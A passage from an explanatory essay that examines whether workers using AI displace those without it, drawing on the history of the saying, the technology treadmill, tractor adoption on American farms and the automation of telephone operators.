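# Do people using AI displace people without it? The competition argument and earlier labour-saving technologies

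## What the saying claims and where it comes from

According to a popular saying, AI will not take your job, but a person using AI will. It is one position in an argument, much older than AI, about what happens to workers when a labour-saving technology reaches their trade. Such technologies, which include the power loom, the combine harvester, the automatic telephone exchange and the office computer, let people produce the same output with fewer hours of work.

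On one account of these episodes, workers lose work only to other workers who have become faster, cheaper or better by taking up the tool. On the other, the tool does the work, so employers and customers need fewer people, and it matters little who knows how to use it. Learning the tool is therefore good protection on the first account but poor protection on the second.

The saying also conflates who loses work with how much work disappears. Suppose a trade shrinks by half and everyone left in it uses the new tool. This could have happened because users displaced non-users, as the saying claims, or because every worker learned the tool and half of them lost their jobs anyway.

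Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A radiologist, for example, searches medical scans for abnormalities, decides what they mean, writes reports and talks to other doctors. A tool is a substitute where it reduces the need for a worker's labour, and a complement where it makes that labour more valuable. The same tool can be both in one job. Software that spots nodules in a lung scan saves the radiologist searching time, and may also make their judgement about the nodules more valuable. Adopters are workers and firms that use a new tool, and non-adopters are those that keep to the older method. Incumbent workers are those already in the trade when the tool arrives.

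Direct displacement occurs when a worker loses a job because the tool now does the work, and no rival using the tool has won that work. Displacement through competition occurs when the work goes to another worker or firm that uses the tool. Taken literally, the saying means that AI causes only displacement through competition.

### The version about teachers

The saying developed in education. In the early 1970s the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, speculating about an "electronic tutor" that would reach people by satellite, remarked that "any teacher who can be replaced by a machine probably should be". According to Monash University's *Any teacher who can be replaced by a machine should be …*, Clarke also thought the world would always need good teachers. His remark is about a machine replacing a bad teacher and does not mention a rival teacher.

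Language teachers credit a version of the saying about computers to Ray Clifford of the Defense Language Institute, the American military's language school. TESOL, an association for teachers of English to speakers of other languages, opens the preface to its technology standards with it: computers will not replace teachers, but "teachers who use computers will replace teachers who don't". TESOL Globe (2012), a newsletter for the profession, dates the standards to 2008. The preface gives Clifford's name and employer, but no year or occasion. Clifford had been lecturing on the subject for some two decades by then; *The Status of Computer-Assisted Language Instruction* (1986) is Clifford's keynote from a conference in Monterey. The line may well come from those years, but the attribution is second-hand and the wording varies. *Never Send a Teacher to do a Machine's Job* (2015), a blog post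 from Transparent Language, which sells language-learning software, credits Clifford with a version in which the teachers who replace others are those who use technology "well", which makes it a forecast about skill rather than about having a tool.

Others in education made similar predictions. An opinion article in Education Week (1995) warned that teachers "won't survive" unless they changed how they taught. The educator Sheryl Nussbaum Beach thought computers were unlikely to replace teachers, but that colleagues who were better with technology might (Education Week, June 2008).

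The fullest statement is the World Bank's *Will technology replace teachers?*, a blog post that the World Economic Forum (2015) reprinted. Its author, Michael Trucano, had spent fifteen years on educational technology projects, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Trucano answered that technology would not replace teachers but would replace some of the things they do, and that teachers who used it would replace those who did not. He reasoned that machines take over tasks such as the attendance register and the marking of multiple-choice tests, and that schools then ask more of teachers in other parts of the job. He states twice that some teachers would replace others, but gives no comparable reasoning for this prediction and no case of it happening.

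### Whether teachers who avoided computers lost their jobs

Enough time has passed to check that forecast, and it came true only in a weak sense. Garrett (2009) revisited a 1991 overview of language-teaching technology, written mostly for teachers with little or no experience of it, and judged that "perhaps not many" college-level language teachers still made no use of technology at all. According to the saying, non-users lose their jobs to users. But non-users can also become rare without anyone losing a job, because some learn the tool late and reluctantly, and others retire and younger people who grew up with it take their posts. Garrett's remark is compatible with both of these explanations.

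Accounts of the period describe slow, shallow adoption and no wave of dismissals. Cuban's *Computers Meet Classroom* (1993) reports that the share of American schools with computers rose from 18 per cent in 1981 to 98 per cent in 1991, but pupils who used them averaged little more than an hour a week. With so little use, a teacher who ignored the machines could hardly have fallen far behind. Davies (1997), a British specialist in language-teaching software, later added a passage to the web version of his chapter quoting a journalist's verdict that teachers "never really embraced the new tools", and called the point significant.

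Where people with budgets did want to get rid of teachers, they hoped to replace them with machines, not with colleagues who used the machines. Davies repeats a story about a dean of faculty who asked for complete multimedia courseware in five languages by the autumn, and then asked how many language staff could be cut once it was in place. A policymaker told Trucano that computers don't have unions. An entrepreneur told him that the attraction of online courses was paying one teacher to teach thousands. In Trucano's experience this kind of displacement failed too, as he had never worked in a school system where new technology made teachers less central. One of the few actual job losses in these accounts is the opposite of what the saying predicts. In the Education Week article of 1995, the visiting instructor who ran a school's computer project had lost that job, while the class teacher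 who could not work the computer was still there.

Schools are a weak test of the forecast because many teachers have secure posts and pupils cannot easily switch to another teacher. Even if the forecast failed there, it could still hold for freelance illustrators.

### From radiologists to everyone

The saying came to AI through medicine. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that within five years deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would obviously do better than radiologists. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, quoted Hinton at the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting in November 2017 and gave the now-famous reply that AI would not replace radiologists, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* reports the talk. In an interview with Book (2024), Langlotz said the line began as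 a 2017 tweet. *Will artificial intelligence solve the human resource crisis in healthcare?* (2018) extended the line to medical professionals in general and added "probably".

Langlotz (2019) set out the reasoning at length in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, but nearly all of it concerns the first half of the saying, that AI will not do the whole job. Radiologists must recognise thousands of conditions, many of them rare, while AI systems of the time detected a handful of common ones. The number of American bank tellers rose while cash machines spread, and airliners still have pilots despite autopilots. The second half, that users will push out non-users, appears in the editorial's last sentence, and Langlotz gives no argument for it.

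One of the editorial's own examples counts against it. American legislation provided extra reimbursement for computer-aided detection on mammograms, and radiologists rushed to buy the systems, but later research found no appreciable effect on their accuracy. Radiologists who didn't buy them missed out on some fees, but their patients seem to have lost nothing. By the time of Book's interview in January 2024, Langlotz was describing a shortage of radiologists.

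After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people began to apply the saying to workers in general instead of a single profession. In 2023 the economist Richard Baldwin said "AI won't take your job, it's somebody using AI that will ...", a phrase popular enough that Business Insider asked whether it was true in *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024). Lakhani (2023), a Harvard Business School professor, used the saying as a title and argued to managers that customers will come to expect AI in their dealings with companies, so firms must experiment and train all their employees, not only the technical ones. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning project Google Brain, was more careful. In a talk quoted in Slashdot's *AI Won't Replace Human Workers*, Ng said that if AI automates 20 to 30 per cent of a job, the job will still be there, and then "maybe people that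 use AI will replace people that don't".

The saying's best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia. In May 2025 he told a conference audience it was "unquestionable" that AI itself would not take people's jobs, but "you're going to lose your job to somebody who uses AI". Just before that line, according to the transcript, the Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy*, he said "Some jobs will be lost, some jobs will be created", which people who repeat the line tend to leave out. Huang did not explain how those losses fit with his forecast. He called the forecast common sense and recommended that "100 percent of everybody you know" take advantage of AI.

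A few minutes earlier, Huang had described AI in a way that fits poorly with the saying. He said older information technology was a tool that somebody had to sit at a computer and use, whereas AI could automate. He asked the audience to imagine "a digital robot" in a data centre, doing work for them. If AI no longer needs somebody to operate it, it is less clear who the "somebody who uses AI" will be.

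By April 2026 Huang sounded less certain. "It is unlikely most people will lose a job to AI," he said in an interview at Stanford; most would lose it to somebody who used AI, "and so we have to make sure that everybody uses AI". He presumably meant most of those who lose their jobs, though his words literally predict that most people will lose theirs. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won't lose your job to AI*, Angelo (2026) changed the "somebody" to a coworker and reported Huang's argument for optimism. Huang argued that a job's purpose and its tasks are related but not the same, so AI can automate the tasks while the purpose, and therefore the job, remains.

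Several of these people had a financial interest in AI. Nvidia sells AI hardware, including the large systems Huang described in 2025, which cost about $3 million each, so advising everybody to use AI also raises demand for its products. Langlotz disclosed consulting fees and stock options from medical AI companies. These interests don't make the forecast less likely to be true, but it has spread widely through repetition, and its most prominent advocates have offered little evidence that people who use AI will displace those who don't.

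### Four ways to lose work

"A person using AI will take your job" can describe different events, depending on who ends up doing the work and who made the decision.

The employer may give the work to the tool, which is what the dean of faculty had in mind. The saying is informative only if "somebody using AI" means a rival for the same work. If the phrase also included whoever buys the software and switches it on, the saying would apply to every machine ever installed and could not be used to predict anything.

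A colleague who uses the tool may take over the work, like the coworker in the 2026 headline who does in minutes what takes others hours. Employers can speed this up. Angelo reports that 60 per cent of executives in a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, were considering cutting employees who refuse to adopt AI.

A competing firm that uses the tool may win the customer. Lakhani warns managers about this kind of competition. The worker who loses a job this way may never meet the adopter, and may have been willing to use the tool, but the firm failed to buy it or bought it too late.

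Finally, customers may use the tool themselves and need no supplier. BBC Science Focus' *How AI is about to change your job* describes how, early in 2023, a client told the freelance writer Jason Colavito that AI would now write its content for free. The client then offered Colavito a fraction of the normal rate to reword the AI's output. Radiologists had faced the same prospect decades earlier. Langlotz recalled that when the first MRI scanners appeared, some people expected images so clear that family doctors could read the results themselves. That did not happen, because experts had to configure the machines and someone had to tell real findings from artefacts.

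Losing work to a colleague or a competing firm is displacement through competition. Losing it to an employer's machine, or to a customer who no longer needs a supplier, is direct displacement. Real cases blur. An employer who cuts a team from five people to two, and gives the two survivors an AI system, has handed work to the tool and to colleagues in one decision. Two questions help to sort out such cases:

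1. Would the worker have lost the job if no rival had used the tool?
2. Would the worker have kept the job by using the tool?

The saying is right as an explanation when workers lose their work to competitors who use the tool, and right as advice when those workers could have kept it by using the tool themselves. Either can be true without the other. A workshop may lose its trade to a factory whose machines the workshop's workers could never have afforded. Competition displaced them, as the saying claims, but "learn the tool" would have been useless advice. Or a client may replace a writer with a chatbot, with no rival writer involved, but might have stayed with the same writer at a lower, AI-assisted price. In that case the saying is wrong about the cause, but its advice is still sound.

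Learning to use AI can save one worker's job without saving everyone's. Suppose an insurer needs 100 reports a month and employs five people who write 20 each. An AI system lets each user write 50. If two of the five adopt it, they can write all 100, and the other three lose their jobs to people using AI, as the saying predicts. Any one of the three could have kept their job by learning the system first, but one of the two who stayed would then have lost theirs. If all five learn it, the insurer still needs only two people, unless it wants more reports because they are cheaper.

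Both questions are about something that did not happen, so nobody can answer them by watching a single worker. The evidence has to come from comparisons, such as between places that got a machine early and those that got it late, or between firms that bought it and competitors that did not.

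## The case that people using a tool displace people without it

Since the nineteenth century, economists have had a good reason to think that people who use a tool displace people who don't. Their argument is based on costs and prices, and it holds even if nobody intends to replace anybody.

Suppose every firm in a trade makes the same product for 10 a unit and sells it for 10. The cost includes ordinary pay for the owner, so a firm that breaks even still provides a living. A new tool then lets one firm make the product for 7, including the cost of the tool. This adopter can keep its price at 10 and earn 3 a unit, or charge 9 and take customers from its rivals, earning 2 a unit but selling more. Economists use the term "business stealing" for sales that an adopter gains from competitors rather than from market growth, and they have measured it among firms that buy robots.

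Other firms copy the adopter, and as they all try to sell their extra output, the price falls. At a price of 8, adopters still earn 1 a unit and non-adopters lose 2. At 7, adopters break even and non-adopters lose 3. The non-adopters now have to adopt or leave the market. When a firm leaves, its employees lose their work to people elsewhere who use the tool. A firm that adopts at this stage stops losing money but ends up no richer than it was before the tool existed, because customers get the saving through the lower price.

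Self-employed people can stay in business longer. If 4 of the original 10 was the owner's pay, the owner still takes home 1 at a price of 7. Many people will accept that for years if they have no better option, so the damage may appear as low income long before lost jobs.

Much the same arithmetic applies between colleagues. If two clerks earn the same wage and one uses a new program to handle 50% more claims, the employer pays more for each claim the other handles. The slower clerk could accept lower pay, but few offices set wages that way, and dismissal is simpler.

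### From Marx to the treadmill

Marx worked through a very similar case in *Capital Volume One* (1867). In a twelve-hour day, a workshop makes 12 articles, which sell for a shilling (twelve pence) each. Materials and equipment cost sixpence per article. One capitalist then finds a way to make 24 a day, which in Marx's reckoning lowers the cost of each to ninepence. To sell twice as many, he has to lower his price, say to tenpence. With wages at five shillings a day, his daily profit rises from one shilling to three.

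The innovator's extra profit lasts only until his competitors use the same method. Once the price falls to ninepence, his profit is back to one shilling a day. A competitor who still makes 12 articles a day now takes in nine shillings, spends six on materials and equipment and five on wages, and loses two. Marx does not calculate this loss, but it shows why he wrote that competition "forces his competitors to adopt the new method". His example slightly overstates the innovator's profit because it includes no charge for a new machine.

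Marx had already described where this leads in an earlier work, *Wage Labour and Capital*. He argued that competition spreads every new method to all producers, leaving the capitalist with only the obligation to supply more goods for the same money. Small manufacturers, in his account, cannot survive because they cannot produce on the ever larger scale that competition requires. He also thought that capitalists win these battles "less by recruiting than by discharging the army of workers". An employer replaces workers with a machine to undercut a rival, and the rival must then do the same or close. Marx therefore saw competition as the reason employers let machines take jobs, whereas the saying treats it as an alternative to machines taking jobs.

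Schumpeter (1950), in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, took from Marx the idea that capitalism is always changing, and called its central process "creative destruction", in which new products, methods and kinds of organisation keep destroying the old ones. He thought price competition between similar firms mattered much less than competition from a firm with a decisive advantage in cost or quality, which threatens its rivals' "foundations and their very lives". In retail, for example, a small shop is endangered by department stores, chain stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets rather than by another small shop.

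Schumpeter added in a footnote that small shopkeepers can never adapt to competitors who can afford to sell goods at the price the shopkeepers pay for them. He also held that this kind of competition "disciplines before it attacks", meaning that firms change their ways because they fear a rival who has not yet arrived. If so, a trade might adopt a tool under heavy competitive pressure while hardly any non-adopters go out of business, and a low number of such failures would not refute the argument.

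The American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane gave the argument its best-known form in 1958, as the technology treadmill. It concerns farmers, who, unlike Marx's capitalist, cannot undercut anyone. A wheat farmer is a price taker, meaning the farm is too small to affect the market price and can sell all it grows at that price. *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005), from the Canadian farm-policy institute CAPI, explains that any technology that lowers costs or raises yields improves the individual farmer's return, so each farmer always has a reason to adopt it.

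Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, a chapter of an international assessment of agricultural research, describes what happens next. Early adopters make a windfall while the price is still high. As more farmers adopt the technology, total production rises and the price falls. Farmers who have not adopted it then earn less for the same work. Eventually those who are too poor, small, old or ill to adopt it give up, and the remaining farmers take over their resources, often using the windfall they made earlier.

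The price falls a long way because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent, and for food it is low. If it were 0.25, farmers could sell 5 per cent more only if the price dropped by about 20 per cent. For a product with an elasticity of 2, selling 5 per cent more would take a price cut of only 2.5 per cent, which would hurt non-adopters much less.

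A horse farmer on the treadmill still sells the whole crop and loses no customers to a neighbour, but gets a lower price and may never learn whose tractor caused it. This makes the competition argument stronger than the saying, which suggests that one particular person takes another's job. It also makes the argument harder to test, because no record will show work passing from one person to the other.

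### What happened to farms without tractors

The mechanisation of American farms is the obvious place to test the treadmill. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) compiles official figures on the change from horses and mules to tractors. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The number old enough to work peaked at 20.7 million in 1923 and fell to fewer than 3 million by 1960. The number of tractors rose to about one million in 1929 and more than 4.5 million in 1960.

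| Year | Farms with tractors (%) | Farms with horses or mules (%) | Tractors' share of pulling power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6 | about 93 | 10.8 |
| 1930 | 13.5 | 79.9 | 40.0 |
| 1940 | 23.1 | 71.5 | 64.8 |
| 1950 | 46.9 | 54.0 | 87.7 |
| 1959 (power: 1960) | 72.3 | 30.6 | 96.6 |
| 1969 | 80.8 | 20.0 | no figure |

The table, based on Olmstead and Rhode's figures, shows that a minority of farms had most of the power for a long time. In 1940 fewer than a quarter of farms owned a tractor, yet tractors supplied nearly two-thirds of the pulling power.

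Going by the percentages and ratios that Olmstead and Rhode report, farm employment fell from roughly 13.4 million in 1910 to 7.1 million in 1960, and the number of farms fell from about 6.4 million to 3.9 million. The average farm had 2.1 workers in 1910, counting family members, and 1.8 in 1960. If every farm had survived and shed workers at this rate, employment would have fallen by less than two million. About three-quarters of the decline came from the disappearance of whole farms. The competition argument predicts a pattern like this. If machines had simply replaced workers on each farm, the number of farms would have stayed about the same, with far fewer people on each.

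There is also some evidence that farms with tractors took over land. The Department of Agriculture surveyed early tractor owners about what they had done after buying one. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had enlarged their farms, by an average of about 120 acres. In North and South Dakota, 44 per cent of adopters had added land, by an average of 139 acres. American farmers kept bringing new cropland into use until about 1920, so some of this land may not have come from other farmers. After that the total stopped growing, and a farmer who wanted more cropland generally had to get it from another farmer.

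Tractors gave their owners good reason to expand. A tractor costs much the same to buy whether it ploughs 100 acres or 300, so the purchase cost per acre falls as the farm grows. Olmstead and Rhode also point out that buying a tractor could be profitable even where it cost more per acre than horses. Ploughing has to be finished within a few weeks, and a family with a tractor could plough more land in that time without hiring anyone.

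But farms may have bought tractors because they were already large. To separate this effect from the effect of tractors on farm size, Olmstead and Rhode used state figures from eight census years between 1920 and 1959. They predicted tractor ownership from the cost of tractors and petrol relative to farm wages, and farm size from land rents and the date of settlement. They found both effects. Ten per cent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor (farms with one divided by farms without) by about 8 per cent, and doubling those odds raised cropland per farm by about 18 per cent. These are state averages, because no comprehensive data on individual farms exist, so they cannot show that a farmer with a tractor bought out a neighbour who had none.

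Farm prices also fell, as Cochrane's account requires. *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* (Gardner, 2006) reports that output rose sevenfold over the century with a third of the labour, while the real price consumers paid for farm products fell by half. Tractors contributed to this by replacing horses and mules, which ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 but only 5 million by 1960. The freed land could grow food for people, which Olmstead and Rhode think almost certainly pushed down crop and livestock prices. Farmers who kept horses therefore received less for their crops because other farmers had switched to tractors.

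Non-adopters were squeezed less than in the numerical example because their costs fell too. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 value, after allowing for inflation, and feed had become cheaper along with other crops. In the example, this would be like adoption at a cost of 7 lowering the non-adopters' cost from 10 to 9 or 8. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the rapid spread of tractors on the Great Plains even delayed their adoption in the South by making horses and feed cheaper there.

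As a third choice, non-adopters could pay somebody with a tractor to do the ploughing. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 per cent of tractors did some work for hire, and owners with small farms were especially likely to offer it. By 1954 about a quarter of American farms had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, and many of them probably relied on contractors. Tractor owners had taken over the ploughing on these farms, but the farmers had kept their land.

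### Whether farmers were pushed out or drawn away

The disappearance of farms is weaker evidence for competition than it looks, because many farmers may have left for better work. The economists Yoav Kislev and Willis Peterson proposed this in 1982. According to USDA ERS's *Determinants of Farm Size and Survival*, their model holds that rising productivity in the rest of the economy raised wages relative to the price of machinery. People left farming for those wages, and the farmers who stayed bought machines to replace them and worked more land each. In this account, farmers with tractors took over their neighbours' land but did not force them out.

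Both accounts predict fewer, larger and more mechanised farms, but they differ over the non-adopter's income. In Cochrane's account it falls until the farmer gives up, while in Kislev and Peterson's it need not fall at all, as long as city wages rise faster than farm income. The timing fits Kislev and Peterson's account slightly better but does not settle the matter. Tractors spread slowly during the Depression, when city jobs were scarce, and quickly during and after the Second World War, when jobs were plentiful. The farm population also fell most steeply after 1940. If falling prices drove farmers out, they should have done so in the 1930s too, although on either account farmers with no other job to go to would have stayed.

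The regression doesn't settle the question either. Olmstead and Rhode measured the cost of tractors relative to farm wages, so where factories were bidding up wages, that alone would tend to produce more tractors and larger farms in a state. Their controls for region, year and the cost of land probably remove only some of this effect. The fairest reading is that tractors made farms larger and higher wages elsewhere made it easier to leave, but the relative importance of the two is still uncertain.

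Some farmers had fewer ways to stay in farming than others. Hutchins and De Marinis (2025), in *King and Cochrane*, note that Black farmers fell from 14 per cent of American farm operators in 1920 to 4 per cent in 1969. They connect the treadmill with racial discrimination in policy on land, education and financial assistance. A farmer who wanted a tractor could still be a non-adopter if the lender refused a loan.

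### Hired hands, tenants and horses

Much of the work disappeared on the farms that bought tractors. The Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving 940 million hours of fieldwork a year compared with 1917–1921, and another 760 million hours of caring for horses and mules. Olmstead and Rhode extended the estimate to 1960 and calculated a saving of at least 3.44 billion hours a year. That is the work of about 1.7 million people, or a little over a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

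Some of this fell directly on hired hands. According to many of the department's studies, one of the tractor's main attractions was that a farmer could get the work done in time without depending on hired help. The farmer drove the tractor himself and stopped hiring, rather than replacing the hired man with a better one who had learned to drive. This was therefore direct displacement, even though a person was using the tool.

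These hours are also behind Olmstead and Rhode's best-known estimate, that there would have been at least 956,000 more American farms in 1960 without the tractor. They divided the 1.7 million workers by 1.8 workers per farm. The estimate therefore assumes that the labour saving took the form of fewer farms, and does not show that farms with tractors outcompeted the others. But the assumption helps to explain how the two readings fit together. Farmers who adopted the tractor used the hours it saved to work more land, and the people who had worked that land were no longer needed. Competition for land helped to decide who supplied the labour that farming still required once tractors were in use.

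In the cotton South, even the count of farms is misleading, because the census treated the plot of each tenant or sharecropper (a tenant who paid the landlord with part of the crop) as a separate farm. If a landlord dismissed ten tenants and worked their plots with a tractor, the change would appear in the figures as one large mechanised farm absorbing ten small ones. But the tenants would have lost their work because their own landlord replaced them with a machine, not because a rival farmer outcompeted them.

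The number of cotton growers fell from 1.6 million in 1940 to about 850,000 in the late 1950s, according to FEE, a free-market think tank, while higher yields nearly made up for the lost growers and acreage. FEE was writing to make a political point, but the spread of tractors would lead one to expect this kind of decline. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, the share of farms with a tractor rose from 3.6 per cent in 1940 to 47.2 per cent in 1959.

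Before mechanical pickers, landlords had a reason to keep their tenants. A tractor could prepare and plant the fields in spring, but people still had to pick the cotton in autumn, and landlords who let their tenants go might not get them back. Once machines could pick the cotton too, that reason disappeared. Nobody knows how many of the vanished farms were worked by tenants whom landlords replaced with machines, so the three-quarters figure is best taken as an upper limit on how much competition between farmers could explain.

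Horses are the clearest case of direct displacement, because they could not use the new tool themselves. At first, many farms used both horses and tractors. In 1940 about four-fifths of farms with tractors also kept horses or mules, because early tractors were good at ploughing but useless for weeding between rows of growing crops. Manufacturers gradually adapted tractors to do the horses' remaining jobs. General-purpose tractors, on sale from 1924, could work between the rows. The power take-off, a shaft that drives towed machinery from the tractor's engine, made tractors better at harvesting, and rubber tyres suited them to hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

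Few farmers got rid of all their animals at once when they switched to tractors. Many kept old animals after buying a tractor, and of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 per cent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Numbers fell mainly because breeders bred fewer animals when the price of a grown horse dropped relative to the cost of rearing a colt. A trade can shrink in the same way when employers stop recruiting without dismissing anyone, so a lack of redundancies is poor evidence that a tool is not taking work.

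### When competition can displace non-adopters

Farming suited the competition argument in ways that other trades may not, partly because adopters could expand. A farmer with a tractor could rent a neighbouring field, but a teacher with a better computer cannot easily take on a second class. Costly machines add to the pressure to grow. Martinsson and Storm (2025), in *Conceptualization of How Adopting Novel Technology Induces Structural and Behavioral Changes*, describe how a dairy farmer who installs a milking robot may add cows to use its full capacity or to pay for it. They also note that most conclusions about technology and farm growth come from whole sectors, with little observation of individual farms after they adopt.

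Prices must also be free to fall, or customers must have some other reason to switch. If a government or an insurer holds the price at 10 in the numerical example, the adopter keeps earning 3 and the non-adopter keeps breaking even. Roughly the same thing happened to the American radiologists who never bought computer-aided detection for mammograms. They missed an extra fee but carried on working. Weltagrarbericht presents American and European farm subsidies as the cost of getting the treadmill's benefits without impoverishing the countryside.

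Copying must also take time. If every firm gets the tool in the same week, there are no non-adopters to displace, and the number of jobs left depends on how much more customers buy at the lower price. Tractor ownership among American farmers took half a century to rise from 4 per cent to 81, which gave early adopters plenty of time to profit and expand. Part of the delay was due to the tractors themselves. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that they spread quickly in the few uses that suited the early models, and reached other kinds of farming only as the technology became more general. Farmers in those other kinds of farming went without a tractor largely because none yet suited their work.

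Finally, the tool has to need an operator. A farmer with a tractor could expand only as far as that farmer and a few helpers could manage. Driverless field robots could change this. In modelling that Martinsson and Storm discuss, robots that need a lot of human supervision give large farms a bigger advantage, while robots that need little make small farms more viable. Small owners might therefore compete better against large adopters than they did when tractors spread. Hired drivers would not benefit, because robots that need little supervision leave little driving to do on a farm of any size.

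## The case that the tool displaces workers without any rival

The treadmill explains why a farmer with horses earned less once the neighbours had tractors, but not why the tractor owners stopped hiring farmhands. People who reject the saying consider the farmhand the typical displaced worker. An employer gives work to a machine whenever that is cheaper, even if no competitor owns one.

### When a machine is cheaper than a worker

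The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the standard model of this decision, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, applied to American employment. Making a product means completing a set of tasks, and the firm assigns each task either to labour or to capital, meaning machines and software. Suppose a worker costs *w* an hour and completes *a* units of a task in that time, while a machine costs *r* an hour and completes *b* units. The firm automates the task when

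*r / b* < *w / a*

A clerk who earns 20 an hour and checks 10 forms an hour costs the firm 2 a form. Software that costs 30 an hour to run and checks 60 forms an hour costs 0.50 a form, so the firm switches to the software. This choice doesn't depend on a rival's prices, sales or equipment, so a monopoly or a tax office that wanted to save money would make it too. If the software runs by itself, the clerk can't keep the task by learning to use it, and could match its cost only by accepting 5 an hour.

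Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss of work the displacement effect. Two other effects can offset it. Automation lowers costs, so the firm may sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines can't yet do (the productivity effect). Firms may also create new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

Suppose a product takes an hour of work, divided into four tasks of 15 minutes each, at an hourly wage of 20. A machine takes over one task and does it for 1 instead of 5. The product now needs 25 per cent less labour and costs 16 instead of 20. The firm has to sell a third more to keep everyone employed, so if it passes on the whole saving, the price elasticity of demand must be about 1.7. Now suppose the machine does the task for 4.50. The firm will still buy it, but the product's cost falls by only 2.5 per cent, and the elasticity would have to be about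 13. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the second one "so-so technologies". They displace as many workers as a much better machine would, but do little to make the product cheaper.

Competition also matters in this model, but it can help workers. Rivals eventually force a firm to pass the saving on to customers, who then buy more. Without rivals, the firm can keep much of the saving, so its sales may hardly grow.

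Acemoglu and Restrepo infer from industry figures that American employment grew more slowly over the three decades before their study because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. But industry totals do not show whether people lost their jobs at the firms that bought machines or at those firms' competitors. A better test is a large employer that automated when it had hardly any competitors.

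### Telephone operators after the switch to dialling

In 1920 AT&T, which supplied most of America's telephone service through regional companies, was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were operators. Nearly all of them were women. An operator asked the caller for a number and plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines. Many stayed only briefly. About one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point. (AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.)

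Mechanical switching did away with most of this work by putting a dial on the customer's telephone. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until the two lines were connected. A telephone company spent two or three years preparing for the change, then made it in a few minutes by cutting the wires to the old switchboards. By 1940, 60 per cent of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials.

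Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied how these "cutovers" affected women who worked as operators and women who might have become operators later. They dated the cutovers from an AT&T list and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers, and matched the dates to the full American censuses from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample is 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched.

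Because cities switched in different years, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare changes in a city after its switch with changes over the same period in cities of similar size that still had operators. This removes the effect of national events and of lasting differences between cities. The comparison would still be misleading if AT&T had picked cities where women's employment was about to change anyway, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of this. Population explained the choice of city far better than anything else they measured, and young women's employment rates had not been on a different trend in cities that were about to switch. Some of the timing seems close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

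After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators dropped by 50 to 80 per cent, with no delay.

Women already working as operators were hard to trace because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to follow about 27,000 of them from one census to the next, and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. The effect seems small, given that the machine removed most of the jobs, because most operators would have left within ten years anyway. Among those who would have stayed, roughly one in three no longer had the job.

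Operators over 25 fared worst and were about 7 percentage points less likely to be in paid work of any kind. Operators of all ages who were still working had moved into occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than they could otherwise have expected. That estimate uses typical earnings in each occupation in 1940, because earlier censuses did not record pay. It therefore leaves out any loss of pay within an occupation.

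The dial replaced these women directly, rather than through competition from operators who used it better, so learning to use it gave them no protection. After a cutover, former operators were only about 1 percentage point more likely to have some other job in the telephone industry, and there was no clear rise in the share working at private switchboards in offices or hotels. Experience gave some protection, because telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and they preferred experienced staff for this more complex work.

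Younger women who entered the labour market after a cutover did much better. The shares who were working, married or still at school barely changed. The table gives Feigenbaum and Gross's estimates of how a cutover changed the jobs of young, white, American-born women, in percentage points of those working.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
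| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Office machine operators | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Sales clerks | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Other office clerks | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Women in their early twenties moved mostly into office work that paid about as well as the telephone exchange, while teenagers more often took lower-paid restaurant jobs. Most of the extra typing and secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed such workers before. For example, a doctor's practice might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross consider this a case of reinstatement, in which employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone companies no longer wanted.

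The finding that young women's overall employment held up is less certain than the finding that operator jobs fell. Operators were such a small share of all young women that the study could only just have detected a fall in employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost. It also could not rule out wage changes of up to 10 per cent in either direction. In cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a cutover. Even if overall employment held up, the recovery mostly helped women who had never been operators and did little for a woman of 35 who had planned to stay at the exchange.

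### Why a monopoly replaced its operators

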